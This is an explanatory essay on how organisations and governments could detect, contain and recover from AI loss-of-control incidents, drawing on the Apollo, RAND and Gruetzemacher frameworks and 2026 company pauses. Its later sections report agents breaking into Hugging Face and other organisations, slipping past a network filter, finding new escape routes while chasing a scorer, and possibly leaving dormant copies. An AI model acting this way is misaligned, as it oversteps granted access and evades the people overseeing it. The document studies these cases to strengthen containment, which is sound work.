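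Three of the four layers prevent dangerous systems from arising, and none helps people survive if oversight fails. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection more evenly. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is again the product of the chances that each stage fails, so halving any one of them halves the total. A society that has already done a lot of prevention may therefore gain more from improving its response, if that takes fewer resources.

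### Apollo Research's playbook

To respond to a loss of control, people first have to agree that one has happened. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews many conflicting definitions of the term. The definition in a bill before the US Senate includes a system operating beyond the scope its operators intended, which might cover the agent that broke into the gym's booking system. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, counts only cases where people have "no clear path to regaining control", and no publicly known incident has gone that far.

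Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

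They used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence when placing 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale. Under that method, a cancelled oxygen contract that killed patients in one hospital would probably count as a deviation, because it would barely affect the national economy. The scale seems useful for deciding when a national government should step in, but a hospital needs a much lower threshold for its own emergencies.

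The playbook concentrates on an agent's surroundings because researchers do not yet understand well which capabilities or tendencies lead to loss of control. It asks organisations to check three things:

- *Deployment context*: whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid or an army, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
- *Affordances*: which tools and resources the agent can use to affect the world, and whether the task requires them.
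- *Permissions*: what the agent may do with those tools, which should be the minimum that the task requires.

The main strength of this approach is that it works whatever the agent's goals are, as when a hospital does not give an agent the power to end contracts. But organisations do not always know what access they have given. For example, agents used OpenAI's package service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. Stix and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access.

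They expect competition to push companies and governments to widen access anyway, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". AI systems would then have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. At best, people could prevent triggers from causing a loss of control by indefinitely maintaining monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

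This part of the playbook is a theoretical argument that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. It gives no date or probability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. The playbook also leaves out the gradual disempowerment of people, which might never produce an emergency to respond to.

### Emergency plans

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and experts disagreed on the best warning signs. The study warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments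 protect employees who report dangers.

Eleven months later, OpenAI's on-call staff identified what the company's agents were doing and let them continue. Such procedures are meant to guide decisions of this kind.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes what the response might involve. He distinguishes "accidental" loss of control, in which systems interact badly or people become too dependent on them, from "adversarial" loss of control, in which a system works against people. These terms describe what the system is doing, so either kind can happen without anyone wanting the harm.

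For accidental cases he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic measures that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like the five-second pause that ended the Flash Crash. These work because breaking the links that sustain the harmful process ends it. An adversary would adapt, so officials would need a series of increasingly drastic steps, each with proper authority and fresh checks of the evidence.

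| Severity | No system is working against people | A system is working against people |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against it |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
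| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting of links between their infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse |

The two kinds of failure may be hard to tell apart at first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to satisfy a scorer rather than fight people, but they kept finding new routes when old ones closed. Responders who mistook such agents for a simple fault would probably restart too early.

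Gruetzemacher wants responders to remove the threat before they relax containment, because relaxing it first would recreate the conditions they started with. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale in July, when agents found new ways out the day after it resumed testing. In a more serious case, a system might leave dormant copies of itself on many devices.

Some resilience measures might let people recover from a catastrophe that would otherwise be permanent, though the damage would still be severe. Gruetzemacher's examples include physical switches that let people quickly shut down energy systems, and hardware that will not run an autonomous machine without cryptographic authorisation. Other measures, such as food reserves, medicine supplies and backup power, would make a shutdown less deadly, so officials would be more willing to order one.

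A hypothetical calculation shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose a shutdown would kill a million people and has a 50% chance of stopping a disaster that would kill 100 million. If the threat is real, the shutdown would save 50 million lives on average, so judged only by expected deaths, it is worth ordering once the threat is more than 2% likely. If reserves cut the deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

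But a lower threshold also means more false alarms, and acting on each one would still kill 100,000 people. NORAD had five serious missile scares in nine months, so officials who acted on every 0.2% risk might do more harm than good if they repeatedly overestimated the danger. Reserves are most useful when combined with better ways to check whether an alarm is real.

### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

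Isolating one company's computers would achieve little against a system that had spread around the world. In another RAND paper, Vermeer explores three measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach. The country could set off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, try to shut down the whole internet, or release specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue system.

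None of the measures is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a summary of the paper. They could cause catastrophic collateral damage and might provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, so a complete shutdown is nearly impossible, and even attempting one could devastate economies.

A pulse would be especially dangerous because another nuclear power might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. It would also damage equipment that people need to survive and recover. Tool AI would do less physical damage, but people would have to give it wide access to the world's computers, so they would need to be confident they could control it.

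Vermeer calls the work a preliminary exploration and limits it to global options, so more local measures might still contain a rogue system if they began early enough. The work shows that governments cannot safely neglect early response on the assumption that they could always switch everything off.

### What governments have prepared and practised

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The paper interprets this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. Its definition of an AI catastrophe could include an event that kills dozens of people, a far lower threshold than harm to a whole society.

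*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the US federal government could better detect and prepare for AI threats to national security, including loss of control. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, argued for preparation and a fast response. Chatham House, the London institute, suggests using existing international bodies, because negotiating a new treaty during an emergency would take too long. For example, the Financial Stability Board already coordinates governments in financial crises and could extend this work to shocks caused by AI.

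Exercises have mostly tested how officials decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They assessed what the attack meant for national security, discussed possible responses and recommended one to the president. Such an exercise can reveal disagreements about authority and gaps in what officials know, but not whether a data centre would shut down if someone gave the order, or how many patients would die as a result.

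For ordinary organisations, the most practical advice came in May 2026 from six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published with its partners, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Among its specific recommendations are that:

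- an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person;
- unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce an agent's permissions;
- organisations should be able to return a system to an earlier version known to work;
- a person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are;
- organisations should test their plans for detecting, containing and recovering from incidents.

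The guidance only makes recommendations, and many organisations may already be ignoring them. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports the guidance's warning that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and that most organisations give them more access than they can safely monitor. Restoring an earlier version of the hospital's agent would not bring back the oxygen, so reversibility also has to cover an agent's actions, not just its software.

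### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work several times in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Anadolu had reported a month earlier that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

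On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

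| Intervention | What came before it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | After harm to outsiders |
| Anthropic's pauses, August | Its models broke into three organisations | After harm to outsiders |
| OpenAI's halt to one training run, September | An agent got past a filter and reached a chatbot | After an escape, but with no reported damage |
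| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model failed internal tests | Before public release |

OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned product because of test results is the best evidence that people can stop in time. But the decision followed a summer of damaging incidents, and OpenAI might have acted differently without them. The other cases suggest that companies stop mainly after something has gone wrong. The public record probably exaggerates this pattern, because a company that cancels a dangerous experiment has little reason to announce it.

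In each case, the company could also switch off its own machines. The pauses are evidence about whether companies are willing to stop, but they provide little evidence about whether companies could stop a system that resisted. Companies can build willingness to stop into a procedure, such as a rule that staff must be alerted and the activity paused until they decide what to do. This would reverse what happened on 27 June, when the run continued by default.

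Cappelen and colleagues argue that stopping an accident can also make a later catastrophe more likely. In their example, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a later system that can evade the measure destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should put more effort into turning accidents and near misses into support for a ban.

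Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who weakened safety rules in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims merely as a means. Companies and governments can learn without allowing an accident. They can publicise near misses, such as the malicious code that a maintainer refused in July, and change their rules as if the harm had occurred.

### Obstacles to stopping in time

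The most obvious obstacle is speed. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping its runs about five and a half hours after an alert. That was more than 40% of the time OpenAI's agents had needed to spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and then only an automatic response would be fast enough. But automatic responses need to be coordinated, since many trading firms made the Flash Crash worse by pausing separately.

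A system may also have copies that nobody can reach. Suppose responders have a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. If there are 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%, and if there are 10,000, it is almost certain. Responders don't necessarily have to find every copy, because a surviving copy can do little if it has nowhere to run, but they do have to control the computers, networks and electricity it would need. Some of these will be in other countries, so a government would need foreign cooperation or have to violate another country's sovereignty.

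Sometimes people could stop the system but would suffer badly without it. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains and losing electricity could affect life-support equipment. The multinational guidance suggests designing systems that keep some functions when others fail, which would let a hospital turn off automated purchasing without losing its stock records.

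Companies and armies may also have reasons to keep a system running. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals, and an army that relies on AI may fear an attack while its systems are off. Cappelen and colleagues add that success is unstable, because developers respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year, its chance of lasting 3,000 years would be about 5%.

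Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that caution can be a competitive advantage. Drawing on Perrow's theory, he expects "normal AI accidents" and says companies and countries should compete on AI's benefits minus the damage from accidents. Suppose one company gains $10 billion a year from AI but loses $4 billion of it to accidents. A more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $1 billion a year. The rival catches up at the end of the sixth year, when each has netted $36 billion, and is ahead from then on.

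Jackson's argument is mainly about accidents much less severe than a catastrophe. A catastrophe could end the competition before the careful company caught up. The argument also works only if companies pay for the harm they cause. In July, much of the cost of OpenAI's mistakes fell on Hugging Face. If the careless company in the example could pass $3 billion of its yearly losses on to others, its careful rival would never catch up.
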